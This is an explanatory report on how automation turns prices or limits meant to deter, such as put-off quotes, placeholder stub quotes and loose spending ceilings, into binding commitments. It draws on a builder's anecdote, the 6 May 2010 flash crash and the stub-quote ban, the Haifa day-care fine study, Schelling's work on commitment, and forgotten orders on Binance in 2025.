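# Deterrent thresholds that automation turns into binding commitments

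## What a deterrent threshold is and what automation removes

A deterrent threshold is a price or limit so extreme that the person who sets it expects nobody to meet it. For example, a builder doesn't want a job that would cost him 8,000, perhaps because the client was rude. Refusing outright would be awkward, so he quotes 50,000 and expects never to hear from the client again.

Usually that works, but sometimes the client says yes. David Getts, an architectural woodworker in the Seattle area, describes one case in THISisCarpentry's *Following the Signs*, a column for the building trades. After an unpleasant visit to a wealthy couple, he worked out the most ridiculous price he could and then doubled it. He also left out the page where a client signs to accept. Three months later, the couple phoned to say they liked the price and wanted to go ahead, and Getts turned them down.

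He could do that partly because he had given them nothing to sign. Consumer NZ's *Quotes and estimates*, a guide for customers in New Zealand, warns that a quote binds both sides once the customer accepts it, so a builder who deals in person is not automatically free to change his mind. But he has time to withdraw the quote before anyone accepts it, or he can call the client and talk them out of the job.

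The builder could instead put the same 50,000 into an online booking system with a calendar and card payments. When a customer clicks "book", the system charges the deposit, blocks out two weeks in March and sends a confirmation, and the builder finds out when he reads his email. The listing is also open to anyone who finds it, on every free date in the calendar, whereas his spoken quote went to one client for one job. He may not much mind the first booking, at 42,000 over cost, but if he has only one crew, a fourth would be a disaster.

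### Three uses for a number nobody should meet

"Deterrent threshold" is an ad hoc label introduced in this report. No established name seems to cover all the cases, which differ in what the threshold's author was trying to do.

The builder's 50,000 is a put-off price, an offer meant as a refusal. The builder has thought about the buyer and wants him to go away.

A placeholder is an arbitrary number entered only because a form or rule requires one, with no thought of the buyer. For example, a shopkeeper who can't save a product page with an empty price field types 99,999, intending to change it later. Stock markets had "stub quotes", which the SEC (2010), the US stock market regulator, describes as offers to buy or sell at prices too far from the market for anyone to intend a trade, such as a bid of one penny.

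A guard is a ceiling or floor that someone sets for safety. Examples are maximum order sizes, credit limits and the spending ceiling that an owner gives an AI agent. An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that acts for someone, for example by searching, bargaining or paying. Whoever sets a guard expects ordinary business to stay well inside it, so they pick a generous figure and stop thinking about it. Other parties can't accept a guard as they would accept a price. A loose guard is still a problem, because a program can reach the limit without anyone's further approval.

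In each case the author asked himself whether anyone would reach the number, but not whether he would be content to follow through if someone did. People normally ask that second question before making a serious offer. Skipping it does little harm if a person must still be consulted before the offer takes effect. If automation removes that step, the number becomes a binding commitment, meaning an obligation that takes effect when the other side meets a stated condition, with no further decision by the author.

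In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) define commitment slightly more broadly, as an actor binding itself to a course of action so that backing out would be impossible or would leave it much worse off. They mostly mean deliberate commitments, made to win trust or to make a threat believable, and they argue that the ability to commit generally strengthens whoever has it, if used carefully. That benefit depends on the other side knowing about the commitment and adjusting to it. The builder with the booking page, who accidentally bound himself to a job he was trying to avoid, gets no such benefit.

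The same work also describes deliberate but inflexible commitments that others exploit by adapting to them. Its example is Red Lobster, whose "Endless Shrimp" offer some have blamed for the restaurant chain's bankruptcy. The chain presumably meant to sell a lot of shrimp, so the offer isn't a deterrent threshold, but it has a similar weakness because its terms are fixed and the counterparty (the other person, firm or program in the deal) can choose when and how often to take them up.

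### The decision between "yes" and the work

Getts's clients had met his condition when they phoned, but he still decided whether to do any work on the house. The booking system turns the customer's click directly into a work order, without that decision.

Most of the time a person simply approves the deal, so it is easy to underrate what else he can do in that gap. He can notice mistakes. A client who cheerfully agrees to six times the going rate may have misread the figure, or the builder may have typed an extra zero. A person can also ask who is buying, and why. Getts wondered how anyone could like that price, and one of his readers suggested that the couple would agree to anything because they didn't plan to pay. A person can limit the quantity, agreeing to one kitchen and declining the next three, or refuse outright, as Getts did. He didn't want to work for people who treated him with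 contempt, which is a reason that a price field can't record.

During the US market crash of 6 May 2010, many trading firms' automated systems paused by design when prices moved too far, and people had to decide whether to switch them back on. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) carries an edited summary of the joint staff report by the SEC and the CFTC, the US futures regulator, which describes what they checked. They asked whether the prices came from bad data and how the moves affected the firm's risk limits and its profit for the day. They also considered whether exchanges might later cancel some trades and leave the firm holding one side of a deal, and whether their own systems could cope with the volume. Some feared that there had been a catastrophe they hadn't yet heard about, and that their trading strategies could not handle it.

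Judgement of this kind is slow. Some of the firms fell back on manual trading and could follow only a subset of securities, because volume had risen nearly tenfold. Being unable to keep up manually is the usual reason for automating, and a good one.

*Book-Smart, Not Street-Smart* (Levy, 2017) makes a broader version of this point about contracts. It examines "smart contracts", agreements written as code on a blockchain (a ledger shared by many computers) that execute automatically once their conditions are met. The paper objects that much contracting relies on terms not being enforced. Employers include non-compete clauses even where state law makes them unenforceable, and employees often obey because they don't know that. Spouses sign infidelity clauses that many courts won't enforce, to tell each other what they expect. Other people have valid rights and choose not to use them. An ordinary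 contract allows all this because the wronged party has to notice the breach, document it and perhaps sue, and can stop at any stage. A smart contract combines the agreement with its enforcement, so even a term meant mainly to deter executes exactly as written.

Levy doesn't claim that discretion is always good. Courts tend to favour parties with money, and automatic enforcement might help people who could never afford to sue. Discretion over prices can also be misused. The freedom that let Getts turn down a rude couple would let another builder turn down clients for much uglier reasons, while a customer who books at a posted price at least gets the same answer as everyone else. So there is a real case for removing the human decision, but it assumes that the author can accept being held to the posted terms, which is almost by definition untrue of a deterrent threshold.

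Having a person nominally present doesn't help much either. Hammond and colleagues recount how an automated US missile defence system shot down a British plane in 2003, killing both people aboard. The operators had a minute to override the system, but they trusted it. A builder who taps "approve" on every booking notification is in roughly the same position, with far less at stake.

The CFTC's *Concept Release on Risk Controls and System Safeguards for Automated Trading Environments* (2013) observes that manual controls at trading firms have in many cases moved "upstream" to the design of the system and "downstream" to its management. People decide in advance what range of conditions the program may face and how it may respond, and they step in when it fails. The builder's judgement moves upstream to the point when he enters the price. He now has to work out beforehand, for every client who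 might turn up, everything he would have worked out on the phone with a particular one. A put-off price is a way of avoiding that thinking, so it works badly in software.

Competition can also reduce the remaining checks. The CFTC notes that trading firms have an incentive to minimise pre-trade controls, because each one adds delay and the firms compete on speed.

### How an order book fills an order

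Many of the clearest cases come from stock and futures exchanges. For each stock, an exchange keeps an order book, a list of standing offers to buy (bids) and sell (asks), ranked by price. Market makers are firms that post both bids and asks so that other traders have someone to trade with.

A limit order trades only at a stated price or better and stands until someone fills it, the trader cancels it or it expires. An ordinary limit order generally lapses at the end of the day, but a "good-til-cancelled" order can stand long enough for the trader to forget it. A market order instead trades at once at whatever price is available. According to the SEC's *Types of Orders*, it will generally execute at or near the current bid when selling and the current ask when buying.

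The word "generally" matters because the best bid is for a limited number of shares. The SEC's *Understanding Order Types*, a staff bulletin for investors, gives the example of a market order for 1,000 shares at $3.00 in which 500 shares trade at $3.00 and the other 500 cost more. The effect is much worse in a thin book. Suppose the bids for a stock are those in the table, the lowest ask is $10.02, and an investor sends a market order to sell 800 shares.

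| Bid price | Shares wanted | Shares sold | Proceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10.00 | 300 | 300 | $3,000 |
| $9.97 | 200 | 200 | $1,994 |
| $9.50 | 100 | 100 | $950 |
| $7.00 | 100 | 100 | $700 |
| $0.01 | 1,000 | 100 | $1 |

The investor, who saw a bid of $10.00 and perhaps expected $8,000, receives $6,645. The last hundred shares sell for one dollar in total, because the exchange's matching engine (the program that pairs buyers with sellers) works down the list of bids by price, and the next bid is one cent. That bid is a placeholder, and the trader who posted it never meant to buy. The trader gets a hundred shares for a dollar, and the investor bears the loss. The overbooked builder, by contrast, is hurt by a threshold the builder set, so a deterrent threshold can hurt either side, depending on who stopped paying attention.

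A limit order would have protected this seller. With a limit of $9.50, he would have sold 600 shares for $5,944 and kept the other 200, which he might not have been able to sell later.

A stop order stays inactive until the stock reaches a stated stop price, then turns into a market order. Investors use sell stops to cap their losses and often mistake the stop price for the price they will get. The SEC bulletin warns that it is only a trigger. Suppose another investor holds 100 shares of the same stock with a sell stop at $9.60. If the exchange triggers stop orders based on the last sale price, the sale at $9.50 activates his. His market order arrives just after the first one has filled the higher bids, so his shares sell for a cent each unless someone has posted a new bid in the meantime. A stop-limit order avoids this by turning into a limit order instead, but the shares may not sell at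 all.

### Why the evidence comes mostly from finance

Finance has the best records, partly because its trades were automated early. According to the CFTC, about 91.5% of exchange trading volume in US futures was electronic in 2012, and some trades went from order to execution with no human intermediary. At one exchange group, the round-trip time for a trade fell from 127 milliseconds in 2004 to 4.2 milliseconds in 2011.

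Exchanges also record when events happen, and after a serious failure, regulators with legal powers examine the records. The CFTC and SEC's 151-page *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) came out twelve days after the crash. According to the SEC's description, relayed in Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010), the report draws on data on more than 19 billion shares traded that day, plus the best bid and offer for over 7,800 securities on each exchange for every millisecond of trading. Investigators can use such records to determine which order met which quote and in what sequence.

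Nobody keeps such records for builders. The Getts story is public only because he chose to write about it. A builder whose booking page sold a job he didn't want would probably do the work anyway, or cancel and refund the deposit. So the large number of financial cases is poor evidence that deterrent thresholds cause more trouble in markets than in other trades.

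## How a price meant to deter becomes a price that is paid

People can turn a deterrent into a price without any software. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) describes an experiment at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. The centres closed at four in the afternoon, and a teacher had to stay with any child whose parent was late. For four weeks the researchers only counted late pickups. Then six of the centres, chosen at random, posted notice of a fine of 10 shekels per child (a little under $3) for parents who came more than ten minutes late, to be added to the monthly bill. The other four changed nothing. Twelve weeks later the six centres dropped the fine without explanation, and the researchers counted for another four weeks.

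The fine made late pickups more common. Before the fine, the six centres that introduced it averaged 8 late pickups a week each. The average rose to about 16 during the fine and about 19 after it ended, though the second increase may be chance. The centres without a fine drifted down from 10 to 8. The researchers repeated the experiment in *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005), and late pickups rose again, most of all among families that had often been late before the fine.

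Gneezy and Rustichini offer two main explanations and admit that they can't tell from their data which is right. The first is that the fine gave parents information. The parents' contract gave a closing time but no consequence for missing it, so a parent who was late too often might fear something drastic, such as losing the child's place. Once the centre announced a fine, parents could infer that 10 shekels was the worst that would happen. The second is that the fine made a favour into a service. Most people try not to take advantage of a teacher who stays late without pay, but they feel free to buy as much as they like of a service that has a price.

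The extra childcare was also cheap. A babysitter cost 15 to 20 shekels an hour, whereas parents paid the same fine whether they were eleven minutes or an hour late. The fine went to the owner, not to the teacher who stayed.

Parents didn't think 10 shekels was too much to pay, so the fine wasn't a deterrent threshold. The centres could have charged more, and Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a very large fine would probably keep parents punctual. In 2013 the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine introduced a tougher penalty. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d’une sanction*, report that the town charged late parents according to their income and the length of the delay, and could eventually exclude the child. Late pickups at its 32 centres fell from about 159 a month to 96. The town had also consulted parents beforehand and explained how lateness affected the staff, so the penalty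 may not explain the whole drop.

Even a very high price can fail to deter. The footballer Neymar's contract with Barcelona had a release clause that let him leave without the club's consent if it was paid 222 million euros. According to the Associated Press, the record transfer fee was 105 million, so Barcelona presumably thought the clause was safe. In 2017 Neymar's lawyers went to the club's offices and paid the 222 million, which DW reported freed him from his contract and sped up his move to Paris Saint-Germain. The Spanish league had refused to accept the money, according to Sky Sports' *Barcelona receive £198m payment for Neymar buyout clause*, but Barcelona confirmed that he was no longer its player. The club didn't have to agree in 2017 because, by signing the contract, it had already agreed to release him to any buyer who met the price. Past prices are a natural guide to what nobody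 will pay, but a single buyer with unusual money or unusual reasons can make that guide unreliable.

### A standing offer is a free option

An option is a right, without an obligation, to trade at a fixed price. Investors normally pay for options because the holder can see how prices move before deciding whether to trade. Copeland and Galai (1983), in *Information Effects on the Bid‐Ask Spread*, compare a market maker's quotes to options that he gives to better-informed traders. His bid is a put option because it lets them sell to him at that price, and his ask is a call because it lets them buy from him.

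A securities dealer makes money from people who trade because they need cash or have savings to invest. He loses money to people who know something he doesn't, since they trade with him only when his price is wrong. In Copeland and Galai's model, he sets the gap between bid and ask to maximize his profit after those losses. The gap widens when the stock is more volatile, because his quote gives other traders an option to trade at that price, and an option is worth more when the stock's price may move further.

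Someone who sets a deterrent threshold gives away an option too, usually on worse terms, because he charges nothing for it and often sets no expiry date. The option is close to worthless on most days. The builder's 50,000 is an absurd price for an 8,000 job in an ordinary month. But after a flood, when half the kitchens in town need replacing and no other crew is free until autumn, some people will gladly pay it, just when the builder has the least time to spare.

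In financial markets, fast programs compete to use such options. When news changes what a stock is worth, quotes posted before the news are briefly out of date, or "stale". Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, analyse "sniping", the race to trade against stale quotes before their owners can cancel them. Suppose a market maker is offering shares at $10.02 when news makes them worth $10.10. He and ten equally fast rivals see the news at the same time. He sends a message to cancel, and they send orders to buy. The exchange processes messages one at a time in order of arrival, so he has only a one in eleven chance of getting there first. Budish and colleagues propose replacing continuous trading with auctions, for example every tenth of a second. That would usually give him time to cancel, and his rivals would have to compete on price instead of speed.

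This market maker is trying to cancel. But someone who set a deterrent threshold may have stopped watching it months ago, so a tenth of a second wouldn't help him cancel, and whoever finds his offer doesn't need to be quick.

### The builder's expected loss

The damage from an offer like this depends on more than the price. A rough model is:

expected yearly loss = attempts per year × chance that no person stops an attempt × units taken before anyone intervenes × loss per unit

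Suppose, using invented numbers, that the builder owes a client 30,000 for any job he accepts and cannot deliver. When he quotes prices meant to put clients off in person, one says yes about once every two years. He nearly always withdraws in time, but one time in twenty he is tired or embarrassed and lets the deal stand, and then he has one job he has no crew for.

Now he moves to the booking site and opens the next 80 weeks as forty two-week slots. He has already promised nearly all of that time to regular clients, whose jobs he writes in a paper diary, so he has room for only two more jobs. Twice a year, somebody's program books all forty slots overnight.

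| Factor | By hand | Automated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 0.5 | 2 | × 4 |
| Chance that no person stops an attempt | 0.05 | 1 | × 20 |
| Undeliverable jobs taken before anyone intervenes | 1 | 38 | × 38 |
| Loss per job | 30,000 | 30,000 | none |
| Expected yearly loss | 750 | 2,280,000 | × 3,040 |

Someone might book forty kitchens at 50,000 each to collect the compensation. A buyer who realises that the builder can't do the work could pay forty deposits, wait for him to fail, and claim back the deposits plus 30,000 for each missed job. Few people would search thousands of builders' websites for terms like that, but a program can do it easily, so automation may increase the number of attempts as well as the damage from each one.

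The total is not a forecast, because the builder would surely take the listing down after the first raid, which leaves a single loss of 1,140,000. He would probably go bankrupt long before paying that, so his customers would bear part of the loss. The model also leaves out his profit on the two jobs he can do, and it treats the factors as independent, although they tend to get worse together. For example, a raid at three in the morning on a public holiday is harder to stop and runs for longer, so multiplying the averages gives too low an answer.

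The model is more useful for comparing remedies. Automation changed three of the factors but not the loss per job. If the builder brought back a review that stopped 19 raids in 20, the expected loss would fall to 114,000. If the site accepted at most three bookings per raid, he would fail to deliver one of them each time, and the expected loss would be 60,000 without any review. With a limit of two, he would earn 84,000 from a raid, though he had been trying to avoid these jobs.

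### Who loses when somebody meets the number

The builder is in trouble because he has sold something he can't supply. When a seller can supply what he sold, an extreme price can bring him a windfall at a careless buyer's expense, as it did for the cryptocurrency trading firm B2C2 in 2017. An extreme bid can likewise benefit the buyer at a careless seller's expense, as the one-cent bid in the thin order book did.

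A very high asking price or a very low bid favours the person who sets it, but a high ceiling on what they will pay, or a low floor on what they will accept, favours the other side. Suppose a restaurant owner lets an AI agent buy fish for up to 90 a kilo. She normally pays 18, but she doesn't want a sudden shortage to leave her kitchen empty. A supplier who learns the ceiling, or who keeps raising his price until the agent stops buying, can charge her 89. At 60 kilos a week, she overpays by 4,260, and a lower ceiling would have reduced the loss.

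A deterrent price is safe only if the person or club setting it would be content to receive it as many times as others choose to pay. Barcelona's clause arguably meets this condition, because the club received more than twice the record fee and Neymar could leave only once. David Getts, the woodworker, wasn't content to be paid his doubled price even once.

"At full volume" matters because the cost of one more unit can change as people take more. The builder profits from his first two jobs but loses 30,000 on the third. At a day-care centre, the cost can fall instead. Gneezy and Rustichini point out that once one parent is late and a teacher has to stay, another late parent adds almost no burden. Even so, late pickups at one centre with 33 children rose from about 12 a week to about 25 under the fine, and it is hard to believe that the staff would have agreed to that for 10 shekels per pickup,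 especially when the money went to someone else.

Whoever sets a ceiling has to ask whether she would be content to pay it on every purchase. The restaurant owner would pay 90 on a bad Friday, but not every week of the year.

### The case for binding oneself

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, argues that being unable to back out can be an advantage. In his example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay only $16,000. The seller has no reason to believe the buyer when he says he won't go higher, so the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $16,001 would then cost him $21,001, more than the house is worth to him. If the seller can see this and can't get the third party to call off the bet, he does best to accept $16,000.

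Commitment matters even more for threats. A union that threatens a costly strike over a few cents an hour would rather not strike, and the employer knows it. If the union can make the strike unavoidable unless the employer pays, the employer has good reason to pay, and the strike never happens. Schelling argues that a threat can hardly be too big, because one large enough to succeed "is not carried out anyway". Its size is a problem only if the other side doesn't believe it. Promises need commitment too. Without the right to be sued, a company would struggle to borrow money, because lenders couldn't hold it to its promise to repay.

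Some of Schelling's examples are automated. He mentions trucks with signs saying that the driver has no control over the alarm and locks, and bank vaults with time locks. These extreme limits work because they allow no human discretion, so a robber gains nothing by threatening somebody who can't open the door.

Software can make commitments that depend on the other side's commitments. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) traces this idea from Schelling to work by Moshe Tennenholtz in 2004. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) uses a version in which each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does, so both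 defect and get 1 point each.

In another version of this game, each player submits a program that can read the other's code before choosing. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) cites a simple program by the economist Preston McAfee, which cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, they get 3 points each. A player who submits anything else gets at most 1, because the other program then defects. Neither player has a reason to switch, so the pair of programs is called a program equilibrium.

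McAfee's program is brittle because it cooperates only with a program whose code is identical to its own. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that adding a comment to one copy of such a program makes the other copy defect, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. A more sophisticated program would have to predict what the other will do, which was impractical for a long time. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which analysing code was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code.

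Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner showed several AI models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini, a 2025 model, was right 88% of the time even with the strategies' names hidden. So a program that uses an AI model may now be able to read another program's commitments and respond sensibly, which makes deliberate commitments in software more useful.

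The builder's commitment is of little use to him, though, even if every customer can see it. The 50,000 price would put customers off just as well if he could still say no. The union's threat is different because the employer won't believe it unless the union has bound itself. Binding the builder to his price therefore takes away his freedom to refuse and deters no additional customers. If anything, it makes the offer more attractive, since a buyer can rely on it.

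A deterrent price that someone has accepted is also harder to undo than a failed threat. Schelling notes that when a threat fails, both sides would like to cancel it, because carrying it out hurts them both. A customer who has secured a kitchen, or a claim to 30,000, does not want to cancel. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) favour more research on commitments in software, but in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* they mention a $20 million loss caused by someone exploiting lopsided payoffs in such commitments.

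The restaurant owner's ceiling is almost the opposite of the house buyer's bet. The buyer set his limit below his reservation price (the worst price a party would accept before walking away) and made sure the seller knew about it. Schelling says that if the seller didn't know, the bet would be "a needless surrender of flexibility". The restaurant owner set her limit at the most she would pay in an emergency, and has to hope that no supplier finds out, because they would all charge 90. If she lowered the ceiling to 20 and told her suppliers that the agent couldn't exceed it, she might well get a better price, but she would risk an occasional evening without fish.

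## Stub quotes and forgotten orders in market crashes

The thin order book described earlier had a one-cent bid at the bottom. Until December 2010, real order books for US stocks often did too, because of a rule for market makers. A trading firm could register as a market maker in any stocks it chose. In return for some privileges, it had to keep both a bid and an ask in the book throughout the trading day, but the exchanges generally didn't restrict the prices. As CFTC and SEC staff explain, a firm that had no capacity left to trade a stock, or didn't want to, could meet this obligation by bidding a penny. With an ask of, say, $100,000 on the other side, it had effectively left the market.

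From 1987, stricter rules had required market makers' quotes to be "reasonably related to the prevailing market". The exchanges later asked to delete this requirement (Nasdaq asked in 2007), arguing that competition and automation had made it pointless. Other rules already stopped an exchange from filling an order at a worse price than another exchange was displaying, and brokers had a duty to get their customers the best execution they could. Orders would therefore go to whoever quoted the best price, and a firm that wanted business would have to quote close to the market.

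That argument was reasonable on almost every trading day, because nobody sells to a bid of one cent while somebody else is bidding $39.98. But both protections compare one quote with another, so they don't help a seller when the one-cent bid is the only one left. The exchanges had kept the duty to quote but dropped the part that made the quotes useful, and market makers entered placeholders, much as the shopkeeper typed 99,999 into his empty price field.

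### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

Share prices were already falling that day because of the Greek debt crisis. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a large fund company began selling E-mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. It wanted to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. According to the final staff report of September 2010, which MarketWatch summarised, the company meant to sell 75,000 contracts worth about $4.1 billion. It used a program set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. As other traders passed contracts rapidly to one another, volume rose, so the program sold faster. It finished in about twenty minutes. The same company had once taken more than five hours to sell that many contracts, partly by hand.

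Meanwhile, buyers were becoming scarce, and between 2:30 and 2:45 the futures market had many more orders to sell than to buy. At about 2:45 the gap between bid and ask widened sharply, and some of the most active traders partly withdrew. At 2:45:28 the futures exchange's software stopped E-mini trading for five seconds, after which the price began to recover.

Many individual stocks were still getting worse when trading firms' automated systems paused and people had to decide whether to switch them back on. The pauses protected the firms but also removed their bids from the order books. The stub quotes stayed because their purpose was to be there when the market maker wasn't trading.

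Market orders to sell kept arriving. US exchanges route these orders to whichever exchange has the best price, and in most stocks that price was still tolerable. In stocks with no ordinary bids left, the orders traded against stub quotes. Shares in Accenture, a consulting firm, had been worth about $40 and traded at one cent. Buy orders also traded against stub quotes, and shares in the auction house Sotheby's traded at $100,000 each.

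Stop orders probably added to the selling. Many investors had set them to protect what they had gained in the market's recent rise, and each sale could push the price down to the next investor's trigger. The staff's preliminary report treats this chain reaction as a hypothesis, and its share of the damage is hard to estimate.

Two exchanges, BATS and Nasdaq, had a safeguard for market orders. They cancelled any part of an order that would trade too far from the best national price at the moment the order arrived. The limit was 5% or a fixed amount (50 cents at BATS, 25 cents at Nasdaq), whichever was greater. This would help a seller whose order was large enough to use up the good bids, but not one who arrived a second later, when the best national bid was already a cent, because a sale at one cent would then be at the best price.

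According to the final report, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices more than 60% away from their 2:40 prices. Many of the orders came from small investors, and the exchanges later cancelled the trades. Yet about 86% of securities never fell as much as 10% below their 2:40 price. The worst prices mostly show which order books had run out of bids, so they are a poor measure of how frightened investors were that afternoon.

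The staff's figures on short sales support the same conclusion. A short seller sells borrowed shares and hopes to buy them back for less. Short sales made up about 70% of the trades against stub quotes between 2:45 and 2:50, and about 90% over the next five minutes. Someone who sells short at one cent can make at most one cent per share and can lose forty dollars. No one would knowingly make that trade, so these sellers presumably did not know what price they were getting.

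### Why funds were hit hardest

About 70% of the securities that fell by 60% or more were exchange-traded funds (ETFs), whose shares trade like those of a company but represent a basket of other assets, usually the stocks in an index. This seems odd at first because an ETF is easier to value than a company. Anyone with a list of its holdings could work out roughly what a share was worth, which was far more than a cent.

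The staff suggested several reasons. A market maker in an ETF normally limits its risk by trading the underlying stocks or a related future. If those prices are jumping around, it can't do this safely, so it stops quoting seriously. Small investors may have used stop orders heavily in ETFs. Large institutions use ETFs to get in or out of the whole market quickly, and many may have wanted to get out that afternoon.

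Routing was also a problem for ETFs, nearly all of which had their main listing on one exchange, NYSE Arca. Shortly before 2:40, two other exchanges stopped sending orders there, which the rules allowed when an exchange repeatedly took more than a second to respond. A seller on either one might then miss a decent bid on NYSE Arca.

Bond ETFs mostly escaped. That fits the first explanation best, since a market maker in a bond fund doesn't need stock prices to value the fund.

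The funds had plenty of willing buyers an hour earlier and an hour later, but for a few minutes nobody was bidding between the market price and the stub quote. Sellers of a $40 share had been protected from a one-cent bid by the other bids in between, rather than by the $39.99 gap itself. The firms that placed those bids were free to withdraw them, and the same panic that made people sell also made those firms leave.

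### The dispute over causes

According to the staff's final account, the fund company's sale set off the fall. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold much for long, bought some of the contracts at first but soon resold them. Other buyers then withdrew.

The preliminary report contains some reasons to doubt that the sale was enough by itself to cause the crash. The sale accounted for about 9% of trading volume while it lasted, and the same trader and others had carried out hedges of similar size before.

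Many people blamed the high-frequency traders instead. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues tested part of this idea in the *Journal of Finance* (2017), using records of every E-mini transaction on 6 May and the three days before it. They found that the most active of these traders didn't change their trading pattern as prices fell. That counts against the theory that their programs became destructive during the crash, but it doesn't show that they were harmless. A program that works well on a normal day can be little use in a crash if it keeps trading the same way.

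People also disagreed about the New York Stock Exchange's practice of automatically slowing trading in a stock after a large price move so that more buyers could arrive. Some thought this made things worse by sending sellers to other exchanges with fewer orders on their books. Others thought it brought in buyers who absorbed some of the selling. The preliminary report doesn't settle the question.

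Which of these theories is right makes little difference for stub quotes. They all concern why the ordinary bids disappeared, and once those bids were gone, a market order could trade only with the stub quotes.

### Replacing a fixed number with a moving band

Market makers had little reason to give up stub quotes voluntarily, because other people bore the losses, at least until the exchanges cancelled the trades. Market makers stopped using these quotes only when a rule required it.

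In November 2010 the SEC approved rules, effective 6 December, that required market makers to keep their quotes within a set percentage of the best national price, meaning the highest bid or lowest ask on any exchange. The percentage depended on whether the stock was in a new scheme that paused trading after a sharp price move. The scheme covered the larger companies and some ETFs, but it didn't operate near the start and end of the day.

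| Securities and time of day | Furthest a new quote may be from the best price | Distance at which the firm must replace it |
|---|---|---|
| In the pause scheme, 9:45 a.m. to 3:35 p.m. | 8% | 9.5% |
| In the pause scheme, at other times | 20% | 21.5% |
| Other exchange-listed stocks | 30% | 31.5% |

The extra 1.5 points are there so that a firm doesn't have to replace its quote every time the market moves by a cent. Suppose the best bid for a large company's stock is $40.00 and a market maker who would rather not trade bids $36.80, exactly 8% lower. If the best bid rises to $40.70, his bid is about 9.6% away, and he has to raise it to at least $37.45. If the best bid falls to $37.00, the rule doesn't require him to do anything. But his bid is now only 20 cents below the best bid, and if he leaves it there he will probably soon buy shares he doesn't want.

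A market maker could set a penny bid once for every stock, without knowing anything about the company or checking the price again. Under the new rule, every permitted bid is close enough to the market price that it might be filled. Stocks sometimes fall 8% in a day, so a firm that bids 8% below the market has to consider whether it would be content to buy at that price, which it could ignore when its bid was only a placeholder. The rule doesn't ensure that firms choose wisely, but a careless bid can now cost the firm money.

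Sellers benefit too. In the example, a seller whose order can be filled only at the market maker's bid gets $36.80 a share, which is a bad price but not an absurd one. When the SEC approved one exchange's version of the rule (Federal Register, 2010), it described the permitted range as broad. It wanted quotes to "bear some relationship to the prevailing market price", but didn't try to make market makers offer good prices.

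But a moving reference can move to an unreasonable price. If there is no best national price, the rule uses the price of the last sale. Suppose every bid except the market maker's disappears for a $40 stock outside the pause scheme. He bids $28.00, and somebody sells to him. The last sale is now $28.00, so his next bid can be $19.60, and the one after that $13.72. Three sales at these prices take the stock down by 66%, and all three bids follow the rules.

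This is much less likely in a stock covered by the pause scheme. The first sale would be at $36.80, and a second, 8% lower again, would take the price about 15% below where it started. InvestmentNews' *SEC bans stub quotes blamed for flash-crash losses* reports that trading stopped for five minutes after a move of 10% within five minutes. The two rules work much better together than either would alone. The 9.5% limit is just inside that 10%, presumably on purpose, so that a falling price reaches the market maker's bid before the pause begins.

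The exchanges also changed their proposals for times when the reference price might be badly out of date. The original versions would have required market makers to quote from the opening bell, based on the previous day's last sale. Under the amended version, the duty starts only after the day's first regular trade on the stock's main exchange, and it lapses during a trading halt until the first trade afterwards. The SEC reasoned that market makers should have time to absorb important news before they have to commit themselves. If a company announces before the market opens that its main product is unsafe, a bid 20% below the previous day's price could still be far too high.

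Following the market all day is tedious, so BATS Y-Exchange offered to enter market makers' quotes and adjust them automatically. This again removes the person from the process, and months may pass without anyone looking at a quote. But because the quote always stays close to the market price, forgetting it is less dangerous than forgetting one with a fixed price.

This requires the system to get the quotes right. The TRADE, a magazine for the trading industry, reports a complaint made after the ban that an exchange had inserted incorrect quotes and that market makers lost money on the resulting trades. The old stub quotes had faults, but they would rarely have cost a market maker anything.

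The ban also doesn't fix the underlying shortage of buyers. Nobody has to register as a market maker, and an exchange doesn't need to have any. Some of the high-frequency firms that supplied many of the ordinary bids had no duty to quote, so they could leave in the next crash as freely as they did in this one. A registered firm that finds an 8% band too risky can give up its registration for that stock.

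### Forgotten bids on Binance

Orders caused similar trouble on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange by trading volume, though no rule required anyone to post them. On 10 October 2025 cryptocurrency prices fell steeply everywhere, and Bitcoin lost about 15% on Binance. Lam (2025), in *Why cryptocurrency prices crashed to zero on world’s largest crypto exchange Binance*, reports that three smaller currencies, ATOM, IOTX and ENJ, fell by 99 to 100% there within minutes. Other exchanges were quoting much higher prices for them at the same time.

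Much of the selling was automatic. Many cryptocurrency traders borrow to make larger bets and put up other currencies as collateral. When a bet loses enough, the exchange automatically closes it, which is called a liquidation. According to *Binance Blames “Display Issue” Behind Altcoin Crash to $0* (Shome, 2025), liquidations that weekend totaled $19 billion, the most ever. Binance's system also sold traders' collateral to cover their losses, which lowered the collateral's price and led to more forced sales. Like the stop orders of 2010, these sales happened because a price had crossed a threshold, at a time when few people wanted to buy.

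Binance's *Statement on Recent Market Volatility and Latest Developments in User Protection Measures* explains that the exchange's order books still contained old limit orders, some placed as early as 2019, for currencies including ATOM and IOTX. Once the newer bids were gone, sell orders kept trading against these old ones, and prices briefly collapsed.

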